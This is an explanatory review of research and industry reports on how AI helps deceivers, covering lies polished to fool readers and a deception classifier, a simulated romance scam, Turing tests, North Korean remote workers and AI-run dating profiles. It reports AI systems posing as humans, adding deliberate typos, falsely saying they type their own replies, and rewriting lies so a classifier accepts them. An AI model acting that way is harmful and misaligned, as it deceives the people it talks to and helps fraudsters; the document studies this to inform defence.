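The −0.25 for direct judgments means that people found the rewritten lies more truthful than the true stories. GPT-4-turbo had rewritten only the lies, correcting their spelling and grammar, while the true stories kept their mistakes. If readers take clumsy writing as a sign of lying, as the research on apparent incompetence suggests, they would have judged the honest writers less truthful.

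About a third of the change came from the true stories, which got slightly lower ratings than before even though nobody had rewritten them. That could be chance, or they may have looked worse beside the lies polished by AI. An honest person who writes a job application or insurance claim without AI could look worse by the same comparison. Rewriting the true stories as well would have shown whether the disadvantage goes away once everybody uses AI.

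Readers in the second experiment also overlooked length. The true stories averaged 360 words, and the lies rewritten for human readers averaged 242. Choosing the longer story would have picked out the true one in about 72% of random pairs, while readers who rated detail did no better than guessing. The gap arose partly because the researchers gave instructions to keep each rewritten lie close to its original length, so counting words wouldn't help against a liar who asked for a longer story.

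Added detail can also put the liar at risk, because he has to remember the brochures in the drawer and an insurer or a police officer can ask about them. Kleinberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which the verifiability approach still worked when liars knew how it worked, because honest people could provide checkable details and liars who did so risked exposure. The judges in this experiment could not ask questions or check answers.

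### Getting a lie past a classifier

The classifier in the second experiment correctly judged about 64% of unedited stories. Its accuracy was 63% when GPT-4o had rewritten the lies for people and 51% when it had rewritten them for the classifier. In both cases, rewriting worked best when the AI was given the judge's criteria. Fraudsters may find it easier to tailor lies to people than to an insurer's software, because they know that people like vivid stories but may not know how the software works.

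Pfründer and colleagues later compared people with Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, at this task. They used a newer classifier trained on the same collection, and only stories that it had classified correctly and with high confidence. The people and the model had up to ten tries at changing the classifier's verdict while keeping the story's meaning and approximate length. After each try, they received the new verdict and the classifier's confidence in it.

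| Task | Llama 3.3 succeeded | People succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie pass as true | 90.6% | 52.7% |
| Make a true story look like a lie | 4.2% | 52.2% |

Llama was better than people at making lies seem true but nearly incapable of making true stories seem false. It made much the same changes for both tasks, adding description, cutting words about thinking and making the sentences more complex. People used more words about the senses and fewer about thoughts when they wanted a story to seem true, in line with theories of deception, and did the opposite when they wanted it to seem false. So people can have a fairly good idea of what a lie looks like even if they are poor at catching lies.

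Pfründer and colleagues also asked Llama to paraphrase the stories, using a prompt that didn't mention lies or truth. After one paraphrase, the classifier labelled 35.4% of the lies as true, compared with 53.8% after one deliberate attempt to fool it. A liar who only wanted help with his writing would often have fooled the classifier by accident. Some of the labels would have changed anyway, because the researchers had started with stories on which the classifier was unusually confident.

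Paraphrasing caused the classifier to mislabel fewer than 1% of the true stories as lies. An organisation that used this classifier would miss more liars as AI editing spread, but it wouldn't accuse many more honest people.

These results don't show that Llama's stories would fool a person, because no one judged whether the stories were true. The classifier's classifications could also be odd. In one of the paper's examples, a person and Llama each rewrote a writer's story about breakfast with a niece. The person's first attempt was rambling and full of run-on sentences, and the classifier classified it as true. Llama's first attempt was a smooth paragraph about creating lasting memories, but the classifier still rated it very slightly more likely to be a lie than true.

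### A week of conversation with an AI

A reader who can ask questions should be harder to fool than one who sees only a finished text. Romance-baiting scams are a hard test of this because the scammer has to keep up a false identity for weeks while befriending or courting someone by text message. The scammer then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from the Southeast Asian compounds where criminal groups run these scams. Most were low-level workers, many of them forced into the job by traffickers. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed after that said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a rough draft and asked for a particular style, such as that of an upper-class professional. They also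 used it to write to victims in languages including Arabic, Spanish and French, and to draft replies from the chat history.

These uses remove signs of a worker's origin from their writing, but the scammers also avoided exposure in other ways. One survivor had played a successful woman in the beauty industry, a job the group chose because most men wouldn't ask many questions about it. Like the sentry who rejected Springfield, the victims didn't know enough to test what they were told. The scammers also dropped people who kept expressing doubts, which is the selection Herley described, except that it happens during the conversation instead of in the first email.

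Insiders had not seen AI run a whole scam. Forced labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to the models, and senior staff took over to ask for large sums. But in one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff only found victims and won their trust, mostly by following scripts. Gressel and colleagues therefore tested whether an AI system could do that part alone.

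The researchers told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI system, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that posed as a software engineer from Mumbai or a social media consultant from Delhi. Both partners followed a plan based on real scams, and on the last day both asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

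Of the 22 volunteers who finished, ten (46%) installed the app the AI recommended and four (18%) installed the one the human partner recommended. Volunteers also rated the AI higher on trust overall. The difference was clearest for emotional trust, but it was not statistically significant for perceived reliability.

Six people are a small basis for concluding that AI scams people better than humans do. The requests also differed, since the AI suggested a productivity app and the human partner a puzzle game, each with its own pretext. The human partners came from a university and took part as part of their regular work, without a scammer's experience or fear of punishment. Volunteers also sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages, so it may have won their trust by being attentive and always available, and one volunteer described it as a very good listener.

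Gressel and colleagues thought perfect prose would give the AI away, so they had it add small typos, loosen its punctuation, break long messages into short bursts and wait before replying. Typos, which once made people suspect fraud, were now used to help the AI pass as human. The experiment can't show whether they contributed to the AI's success, because every volunteer's AI partner made them.

Some volunteers became suspicious, usually because their partner seemed to know so much. One asked whether the partner was using AI to write his answers, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. When the system forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, it apologized for being forgetful, and volunteers accepted the excuse. They could ask anything but had no one they could phone to confirm the answers.

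At the end, the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight, which makes old oddities look like obvious warnings. Hindsight can explain the volunteers' confidence, but it doesn't explain their accuracy, since guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. They must have noticed real differences between their partners during the week without concluding that one was an AI. When they chose, they also had a human partner for comparison and knew that exactly one of the two was an AI, advantages a scammer's victim lacks.

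## Tests of what AI still gets wrong and the new signs it leaves

A recruiter who doubts that an applicant grew up in Leeds can ask him about the local football club. If the interview is by text, the applicant can give the question to a chatbot and send back its answer. This may work if the chatbot can supply what people in Leeds know and write roughly as they do. Researchers have tested both abilities, though mostly not to study impostors.

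### Everyday life in other countries

Ordinary habits make a better shibboleth than encyclopaedia facts because they are harder to look up. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on such habits for more than 30 combinations of language and place. One question asked for the most common snack among Australian schoolchildren. At least five local people supplied the accepted answers for each place. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options came from other countries. In the short-answer version, a reply counted only if it matched one of the locals' answers, apart from small differences in spelling or word form.

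OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 93% on multiple choice but only 59.5% on short answers. The table shows its scores for some of the places.

| Place and local language | Multiple choice, in English | Short answers, in English | Short answers, in the local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (French) | 97% | 67% | 79% |
| Japan (Japanese) | 89% | 54% | 66% |
| Egypt (Arabic) | 94% | 58% | 65% |
| Basque Country (Basque) | 93% | 54% | 46% |
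| Ireland (Irish) | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Morocco (Arabic) | 85% | 43% | 31% |

The short-answer questions are closer to a real check than the multiple-choice ones, since recruiters don't offer four options. But strict matching can mark good answers wrong. When one team had people re-mark its Persian answers, its score rose by 18 percentage points. A rival system that gave the newer GPT-5.2 a library of local material also averaged 59.5%, which may mean the marking lowered both systems' scores.

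The scores also don't show how well another local person would do, since a sixth Australian might name a snack that the first five didn't. If locals matched the accepted answers 80% of the time (an invented figure), GPT-4.1 would be 3.4 times as likely as a Moroccan to give a wrong answer in Moroccan Arabic. In Singapore, where it scored 85% in English, it would be less likely than a Singaporean to give a wrong answer.

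Newer models have done very well on a simpler test, *Global PIQA* (2025), since extended to models from 2026. More than 350 researchers wrote questions about everyday life in their own languages. The main test has 100 questions for each of 136 language varieties, and the model chooses between two answers to each question. About 60% of the questions are on local subjects such as food and customs. The best commercial models average over 90%.

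In eight of the languages, though, no model reached 80% on a test where guessing would score 50%. The best score was 59% for Burushaski, 63% for Meitei, 65% for Ekpeye and 70% for Sundanese. Sundanese has tens of millions of speakers, so the likely problem is a lack of written text to learn from. In Lingala, the best model got 92% on general questions translated from English but 72% on questions written by Lingala speakers, which suggests that it was weaker on the speakers' way of life than on their language. The 72% comes from only 100 questions, so the true score could easily be anywhere from 62% to 80%.

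### Knowledge of one county

A model that can answer questions about American customs may still do badly on questions about a particular town. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models on questions about 526 US counties, drawn from census data, local news and local Reddit forums. The best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, got 56.8% of the non-numerical questions right, compared with 52.5% without search. (The paper reports a gain of 13.6 points from search, but that figure matches the gap between this system and a smaller Gemini model.) Search lowered GPT-4.1's score from 47% to 36%. On questions with a numerical answer, such as a county's median household income, no system got more than 15.5% right.

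Many residents would also fail these questions, so the scores don't show that county-level knowledge is a good way to catch an impostor. Few people know the median income where they live, let alone how much of the cropland gets fertiliser, and Gao and colleagues did not test residents. A sentry needs questions that most locals can answer and an AI system can't, and *LocalBench* doesn't show how many of its 14,782 questions are like that.

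### New words and popular culture

Recent vocabulary is another possible test, because a model learns from text written before its training ended. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,785 words and phrases that entered Korean news between 2020 and 2024. One is *hokangseu*, a blend of "hotel" and the French *vacances* that means a holiday in a hotel near home. When picking the new word missing from a sentence, GPT-5.4 was right 66% of the time and GPT-4.1, about a year older, was right 55% of the time. Linguistics students did better than GPT-5.4 on a sample of the questions. The models' mistakes were mostly other new words from the same general area, which a Korean reader might notice.

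The models also wrote worse definitions of newer words, but an example of the word in use partly made up for this. With an example, GPT-5.4's average mark rose from 7.5 to 8.7 out of 10. An impostor can find such an example by searching for the word, if someone has used it in public. Lee and colleagues left out expressions used by only one group, which would make the best shibboleths. Such slang may well be harder for models, since its meaning can vary between communities, as *CIBuzzBench* (2026) notes in its review of research on Chinese internet slang.

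The sentries of 1944 preferred questions about popular culture, such as who Mickey Mouse's girlfriend or Betty Grable's husband was. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested 30 freely downloadable models on thousands of multiple-choice questions from a French quiz site. The models were strong on history, geography and mathematics but much weaker on celebrities, films, music and news, and they did better on older periods than on recent ones. All 30 chose the correct diameter for a golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville, but only four chose the correct answer about what was on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, got from a merchant.

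In a small comparison, people's scores fell gradually as the questions on a topic got harder, while a model that didn't know a topic did about as badly on the beginners' questions as on the experts' ones. A questioner could therefore be suspicious of a supposed Leeds United fan who misses easy questions as often as hard ones. However, the models were fairly small and had no web search in the main test, so an impostor could use a much better system.

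### Writing in dialect

An impostor who knows the right answer can still give himself away by giving it in the wrong dialect. Language models tend to favour standard English, and De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*. They took 100 excerpts from interviews with speakers of African American English and asked small models from Google and OpenAI to write the next turn, without mentioning dialect. They then used a classifier to detect five grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "she fun". It detected at least one feature in 5% to 7.5% of the models' turns, compared with 14% of the turns people actually spoke.

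The models used less dialect than the speakers, but that would be very hard to notice in a single reply. Since 86% of the speakers' turns had none of the features either, a turn without them was only about 1.1 times as likely to come from AI as from a speaker. One version of Google's model was the best at recognising the features but used them least, so the models' standard English doesn't mean they can't recognise the dialect.

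Asking a model for dialect can cause the opposite problem. De Timmerman and colleagues cite earlier research in which telling a model to match a speaker's variety of English made its replies more stereotyped. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that AI imitations were more cheerful than real writing. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of several English dialects objected to exaggerated features, such as "youse", in some AI replies. An outsider might find the exaggerated version more convincing because it contains words they associate with the place.

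Only a few experiments have asked native speakers whether they would accept AI-written text. In *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian*, Winkler, Blaschke and Plank (2026) showed 76 Bavarian dialect speakers nine sentences by GPT-4o-mini and one by a human translator. The speakers rated how dialectal each sentence was and whether they would say it themselves. The researchers converted both ratings to a scale from 0 to 3.

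| Sentence | How dialectal | Whether they would say it |
|---|---|---|
| By GPT-4o-mini (average of nine) | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| By a human translator | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The speakers could tell the AI's Bavarian was weak. But they weren't sure they would say the human sentence either, and people from the translator's region rated it higher. Bavarian varies from place to place and has no standard spelling, so a strict local judge could reject a genuine speaker from another part of Bavaria. The comparison is also rough because it includes only one human sentence.

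GPT-4o-mini was a small, general-purpose model, and training can improve dialect considerably. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on text from 18 varieties of English and then on Australian, Indian or northern British English. They wanted a model to write "summat were up wi' the courier" when a northerner might. Native or near-native speakers found text from a model trained for one variety more dialectal than text from a model trained on all three together. However, the training method that pushed hardest for dialect features did not produce the text that people found most dialectal.

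Sounding recognisably northern is easier than passing as a northerner. *DiaLLM* used only two judges for each variety, and they compared AI texts with one another, so it doesn't show whether someone from Leeds would believe the writer was local.

### Copying one person's style

An impostor sometimes has to sound like a particular person, such as the manager whose name is on an urgent request for payment. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well six language models could imitate the writing of 400 ordinary people. They gave the models five samples of each person's writing and a summary of what to write next, then used software to compare the results with the person's real text. The models came closer to the person's style in emails and news articles than in blogs and forum posts, where their tone was generic. Giving them more samples helped little.

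*PersonalBench* (2026) suggests that AI gives each author it imitates a distinct voice, but one that is usually not very close to the author's own. Software scored 0.92 at telling the AI's imitations of one author from its imitations of another, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.63 at matching the imitations to each author's real writing.

Zeng and Nini's *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that GPT-4o's imitations did not get past established programs for checking authorship. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) calls the evidence contested because other researchers have had more success with elaborate instructions. It adds that people may find the imitations hard to spot.

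A clerk who gets an email from her manager can compare it only with her memory of how the manager writes. Even if she had authorship software, an unusual request could make it less accurate. Haining Wang's survey, *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, describes a program that identified authors perfectly until researchers swapped the subject matter of the training and test texts, which cut its accuracy to 45%. If the manager has never asked for an urgent transfer before, neither the clerk nor the software has a good sample to compare the email with.

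### Recognising text written by AI

The generic tone that spoils an imitation can itself reveal AI use to readers who recognize it, but early research suggested that few did. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman asked 4,600 people to identify AI-written dating, job and holiday-rental profiles, and they did little better than guessing. They took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, although AI could easily produce all three. By exploiting these assumptions, the researchers got AI to write profiles that seemed more human than real ones.

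Two years later, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, reported almost the opposite. They hired readers to judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles were written by people or by AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro). Five readers who often used chatbots for writing misclassified only one article by majority vote. These readers had no special training or feedback, and they did better than most of the automatic detectors. They remained accurate when the researchers had paraphrased the AI text or tried to make it seem human.

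Experience probably explains much of the difference, but the tasks also differed. An article gives a reader far more evidence than a short profile, and a vote among five people corrects individual mistakes. A bank customer reading a three-line text message has neither advantage. She may also use chatbots too rarely to recognize their writing.

The models that Russell and colleagues used date from 2024, so the result doesn't show how well these readers would do against the models of late 2026. The readers relied heavily on particular words, which a user can tell a chatbot to avoid, as some fraudsters do. They also noticed subtler patterns that a list of banned words wouldn't remove, and other evidence suggests that some of these are hard to remove by instruction. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a commercial detector still readily identified text as AI-written when the model was imitating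 a real person's writing. But those models were also from 2024 and 2025, and a detector may pick up patterns that people miss.

Even a reader who always recognised AI writing would learn little from it about who was lying once most honest people used AI too. If, hypothetically, 95% of deceivers and 80% of honest people used AI, AI writing would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 as a sign of deception.

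AI writing does expose lies about who wrote the text. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay as her own makes a false claim that a good reader can catch. The AI system that told a volunteer on WhatsApp it was typing its answers between work projects also made such a claim. An applicant who asks AI to tidy his letter usually makes no false claim about who wrote it.

### Invented signs of belonging

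The AI on WhatsApp made deliberate typing mistakes to seem human. In the Turing test, a judge messages an unseen partner and tries to work out whether it is a person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run this test several times with language models.

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games when it had its best instructions, and they took real people for human in 66%. The judges said they had relied mainly on linguistic style (35%) and on social and emotional traits (27%). In a more controlled experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time.

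For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had each judge chat with a person and an AI at the same time and decide which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a casual character who used slang, judges picked it as the person more than 70% of the time. In those chats, seeming more human was evidence that a partner was the AI.

Without the character, students could tell GPT-4.5 from a person, though paid online judges still couldn't. The instructions changed the AI's whole manner, so the experiment can't show how much the slang contributed. The slang plausibly helped, since many earlier judges looked at style. Neil Kirk gave a similar explanation for why Scots leaned towards "human" when they heard AI voices in Dundonian, saying that people don't expect a machine to talk like that.

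These judges were strangers who had a few minutes and only text to go on. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that seeming like a person in general is different from passing as a particular one, which none of the tests measured. Casual internet slang is also about the easiest sign of group membership for a model to fake, because people write so much of it online. People write far less Bavarian, and the speakers in Winkler's survey were not impressed by the AI's version. Judges in the 2023 test did better if they knew more about language models or had played more games, so some of the AI's advantage may shrink as judges gain practice.

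Faked signs also make genuine ones less reassuring. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that 60% of people from a town use its slang and only 5% of impostors manage to. A local is then twelve times as likely as an impostor to use it. If AI allows half of the impostors to use it, that ratio falls to 1.2, even though the locals write exactly as they did before.

### Which signs are likely to last

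Some of the remaining weaknesses should shrink with better models or more training text. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4.1 by more than eleven points at choosing new Korean words, and small models learned to write recognisable dialect from about 20 million words and word fragments, which is very little by the field's standards. Clumsy Bavarian and the words that a chatbot overuses are signs of a particular generation of models, and someone who relies on them may not notice when they are out of date.

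New slang is a more durable test in one respect, because people keep inventing it. But each word is useful only until it appears in enough public text for a model to learn it or a search to find it. Slang tests also catch honest people. A Korean who emigrated from Seoul in 2015 may not know what *hokangseu* means.

A test based on knowledge that nobody has written down works however good the model is. A model can't learn from its training what the children at one school called the caretaker if none of them ever posted it. A former pupil can use the nickname to test someone who claims to have been in her class, because an impostor using a chatbot could only guess. The person asking has to know the answer, so a recruiter in another city couldn't use this test.

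## Reports from real deceptions by remote workers, scammers and propagandists

North Korea's government has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies, under stolen, rented or invented identities, to earn money despite international sanctions. Most of them live in North Korea, China or Russia, according to Microsoft's report *Jasper Sleet* (the company's name for the group). A worker applying to an American firm usually claims to live in the United States. An accomplice there receives the work laptop and keeps it online, often with many others in what investigators call a laptop farm, so the worker can control it from abroad.

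The workers lie about where they are from, so an accent, an odd idiom or ignorance of local life could expose them. But these cues didn't keep them out before chatbots were common. The US government found that more than 300 American companies had unknowingly employed them between 2020 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that period. Accomplices sometimes took the interviews, so the employer may have heard a local speaker instead of the worker. The scheme was possible without AI, though AI may have made it easier or let less fluent workers join.

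### What the workers asked a chatbot

The most detailed description of how North Korean workers use AI is in the *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Investigators examined many accounts that the workers had used to get and keep jobs at technology companies. About 80% of the use was consistent with already having a job. By task, 61% was work on the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% was general programming, 10% was interview preparation and 3% was server-side programming. The breakdown has no category for language or culture, so it doesn't show how much of the use went into hiding a foreign origin.

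The remote workers had Claude research cultural references that would make them seem authentic, explain workplace norms and write replies that hid their weak English. In one published example, the user asks what someone meant by "we had our first picnic of the season". In another, the user asks about the emoticon ^_^.

Anthropic labels these examples as simulated. They illustrate the kinds of request its investigators found, and the broken English in them is not a sample of how the workers write.

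A worker who didn't understand the picnic remark would once have had to ask a colleague, guess or say nothing, and any of these might have seemed odd. Now he can ask a chatbot in private and send a suitable reply. The chat log shows his confusion, but the employer never sees it. Even the log would be weak evidence of deception, because an honest programmer who had recently moved to the United States might ask the same thing.

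In other simulated prompts, a user puts an identity together by asking whether the University of Manchester teaches computer science, which country the name Isabella Martinez suggests and what an Australian phone number looks like. In one, the user asks for a summary of the applicant's experience in simple English, without words typical of AI. If real workers made requests like that one, they knew that polished writing could look suspicious too.

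Anthropic concludes that the workers could not write code or communicate professionally without Claude, but Microsoft calls them highly skilled, and some of the companies they deceived considered them among their most talented employees. The two accounts may describe different people, because Microsoft has tracked the scheme since 2020 and Anthropic saw only workers who used Claude. Anthropic also saw only the tasks they brought to Claude. A worker who could answer a routine email on his own had no reason to ask for help with it, so his chat history would make him look less capable than he was.

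The same problem affects any estimate of how much the language help mattered. Anthropic could read a polished reply before the worker sent it, but it couldn't observe what the colleague would have thought of the unpolished one. The unpolished reply might not have raised suspicion, because programmers in international teams regularly get clumsy messages from honest colleagues.

### Names, voices and rehearsed interviews

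The workers also use AI to choose names. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes them asking for lists of culturally fitting names and matching email address formats. Its example, a request for 100 Greek names, is Microsoft's own illustration. The gain from such lists is probably small, because anyone could find Greek names before AI. Help with writing is more useful to someone maintaining several identities. The workers use AI to translate messages and documents, suggest suitable answers to emails and keep each identity's tone consistent across email and chat.

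Microsoft also saw their CVs become more polished and lose their grammatical errors, and it attributes the change to AI. A recruiter who used to reject clumsily written applications would now let more of theirs through.

An accent is harder to hide than bad grammar, because the applicant has to speak without much time to prepare. In its earlier account, Microsoft described workers experimenting with voice-changing software. By March 2026 it had observed them using such software in interviews to mask their accents, and it says this helped them pass as Western candidates. It gives no figures for how often this worked, and "voice-changing software" could mean anything from a program that deepens the voice to full accent conversion. The interviewer may also not have minded an accent, since a worker can choose an identity that explains it, such as an immigrant's.

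The login company Okta found signs that accomplices in the North Korean (DPRK) IT contracting scheme use AI to coach applicants. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* examines which online services people in the scheme signed into. US authorities and other trusted parties had already identified these people. Some of the services stage a mock first interview by webcam, record it and suggest improvements, including to the applicant's lighting and way of talking. Others translate speech and text in real time, or combine the messages of many identities in one place.

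The accomplices also had accounts on platforms where employers advertise jobs. Okta suspects they used these accounts to post vacancies at fake companies and collect honest applicants' CVs and cover letters. They would then have genuine local examples to copy, and could see which applications the screening software rated highly.

Okta's researchers could not see what anyone did after logging in, so they inferred these uses from what the services offer. If they are right about mock interviews, that practice matters more than better CVs. It lets applicants fail repeatedly without any employer knowing, and in Fearon's model, help with passing the check itself lets the number of impostors grow.

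### How investigators find the workers

The signs that Microsoft tells employers to watch for have little to do with language:

- The employee signs in from two places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them, such as Texas and then China an hour later.
- The work laptop connects from the address of a known laptop farm.
- Someone installs remote-control software on the laptop as soon as it arrives, and uses it together with a service that hides the user's location.
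- The employee's phone number or photograph also appears on the profile of someone with a different name.
- The employee almost never appears on camera.

Microsoft feeds such signs into a machine-learning system that flags suspicious accounts, and analysts review them before Microsoft warns the employer. The workers' carelessness has also helped its investigators, who in October 2024 found a public online folder containing workers' photographs, CVs, account details and payment records. Anthropic found the accounts on its service through public reporting and private exchanges of intelligence, rather than through a question about a picnic.

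Records therefore provided most of the evidence against the workers in the cases these companies describe, as the pay books and the missing trip ticket did in the Ardennes. But the companies would naturally find the workers this way. Microsoft can see where an account signs in from but doesn't hear the job interview. If a manager rejected an applicant because his story about growing up in Texas sounded wrong, the case would probably never reach a threat report.

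The published reports may also leave out how an investigation started. A manager who finds a new employee's small talk strange might ask the IT department to check his laptop, and the report would then attribute his discovery to the login records. The surveys on discovered lies found a similar gap between what made people suspicious and what exposed the lie. If odd remarks prompt some of these checks, a chatbot that explains things like picnics can delay a worker's exposure without changing the login records.

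Loss figures don't show whether AI erased the workers' tells either. Anthropic cites FBI assessments that the scheme earns North Korea hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In a case that US prosecutors brought in January 2025, the accused had placed workers at 64 or more American companies and earned at least $866,255 from ten of them. These amounts would be the same whether interviewers heard no accent, heard one and thought nothing of it, or spoke to an accomplice.

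Seeing someone on camera is becoming a weaker check on who they are. Okta reports that people it strongly suspects of being North Korean workers have used live deepfake video to show a different face in interviews. Workers have also paid accomplices to attend meetings in their place.

Some interviewers reportedly invite applicants to insult Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader. The request tests whether an applicant is willing to say the insult, perhaps with a supervisor in the room and a recording running. It doesn't test his knowledge, because a chatbot could supply an insult in a second. In Bacharach and Gambetta's terms, the insult costs most applicants almost nothing but could cost a North Korean a great deal, however good his English is.

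The question also has weaknesses. An honest applicant might refuse because it seems unprofessional or because he has relatives in North Korea. An accomplice who takes the interview can answer freely, and the North Korean government could permit the insult once enough employers ask for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of North Korean workers refuse and 5% of honest applicants do. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 16, far better than most of the signs discussed so far. But if one applicant in a thousand were a North Korean worker, only about 1.6% of those who refused would be North Korean workers. An employer could therefore use a refusal as a reason to check an applicant's documents, but not as sufficient grounds to reject him.

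### How much spam AI writes

Most fraud takes far less effort than holding down a job under a false name. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) analysed unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025 to measure how much of this fraud uses AI. The email security company Barracuda supplied the emails.

Nobody can know for certain whether a person or an AI wrote a particular email, so the researchers assumed that people had written almost everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They counted any older emails that their software labelled as AI-written as false alarms, and used them to estimate how often the software mislabelled human writing.

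By April 2025, the software attributed 51% of spam to AI. For business email compromise, in which the sender poses as someone like a senior manager and asks for a payment, the figure was 14%.

According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the AI-written emails were more formal than the others, with fewer grammatical errors and more sophisticated language, but conveyed about the same urgency. Some were reworded versions of one message, apparently to test which wording got past filters or attracted more clicks. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to reduce typos and grammatical errors and had not changed their strategies.

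This is the best evidence that fraudsters use AI to remove the errors readers have learned to look for. It is compatible with Herley's argument, which is about the absurd story, not the spelling.

The Barracuda data is weaker evidence that the corrections fool anyone. Barracuda had already identified all of these emails as unwanted or malicious, and the researchers did not measure how recipients reacted. If AI helps some emails get past the filters, those emails are missing from the data, and the true share of AI-written spam is higher than 51%.

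The researchers also had no matching figure for honest email, such as newsletters and special offers, so the 51% doesn't show whether AI writing is a useful sign of spam.

The low figure for business email compromise is surprising, because a fraudster posing as a colleague would seem to need good English more than someone advertising pills. One possible reason is that the victim expects a particular person's style, which AI tends to imitate imperfectly. Another is that these fraudsters approach fewer people and so have time to write each email themselves. Many of these emails are also very short, sometimes only a question about whether the recipient is at her desk, which gives a detector little text to analyze.

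### Languages that few foreign fraudsters could write

Fraudsters from abroad have always targeted English speakers, because so many people can write at least passable English. Hardly any of these fraudsters could write Japanese or Icelandic, and native readers could often spot a bad machine translation at once. If AI erases linguistic tells, people in Japan and Iceland should have lost more protection than people in the United States.

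Barracuda's figures can't test this, since most of the recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. A rise in Japanese fraud losses wouldn't prove it either, because Japanese gangs already write fluent Japanese, and losses can grow when more people bank online or each victim pays more. The best evidence would be that fraud attempts from abroad, counted separately from domestic ones, rose faster in Japanese than in English once good AI translation became available. It would also help to know whether the language of the messages improved at the same time.

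Individual cases show that a deceiver can now work in a language he doesn't speak. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user in China who tried to recruit informants in Syria, apparently for Chinese state security. He targeted people who might have access to the new Syrian army's units of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from western China. He spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote his messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in. He also had Claude play an Arabic-speaking consultant who checked the dialect, the military terms and the psychology of the approach.

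Anthropic calls the resulting messages credible, but it couldn't find out what the Syrians thought of them. The tests of AI-written Bavarian and African American English give some reason to doubt this, since models often produce too little dialect or too much. Asking Claude to review its own Arabic might catch a careless mistake but not reliably a phrase that Claude had misidentified as Syrian, and the user couldn't judge the Arabic himself.

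A Syrian who noticed a strange phrase might also have explained it away. These conversations lasted several days and included offers of money, so he had other things to think about besides grammar. He would have needed to know something about AI translation to connect an odd word with someone in China.

### Dating profiles run by AI

The largest scam in Anthropic's 2026 account is a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a Chinese company for users in the United States. The company advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, investigators found more than 4,700 AI characters that had talked to at least 25,000 people. The characters sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person. Users paid for the conversations by buying virtual coins.

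The company told the AI never to admit that it was automated and to deflect requests for photographs or video calls. Asking for a call was a sensible check, but the company had planned for it by paying real people to keep profiles on the same apps, about one for every three AI characters. These people made video calls and followed users on social media.

A call with one of these workers proved that she existed, which made the whole app look genuine. But she hadn't necessarily written her messages, because a second AI model offered each worker three possible replies to send with a tap.

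The company's software also tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot, so some people must have noticed something, though Anthropic doesn't say how many. Victims rarely learn whether their suspicions were right, but operators with such a list can see which replies caused doubt and change them.

Even someone who read the full conversations would have struggled to recognise the fraud. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed that users were paying for what they thought was a real person. The evidence Anthropic published consists of web domains, a network address and the names of the apps.

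### A propaganda site before and after AI

Propagandists who write for people in another country have to hide where they are from. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has found state-backed groups from Russia, China, Iran and Israel trying to use AI in disinformation campaigns. For one Russian campaign, researchers could compare a website before and after its operators adopted AI.

The website DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. It helped spread false stories about Ukraine, including a claim that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Most of its articles served to make it look like a normal news site. Until September 2023, the operators copied these word for word from other outlets, mainly the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September, they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, many of them from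 Fox News and Russian state media.

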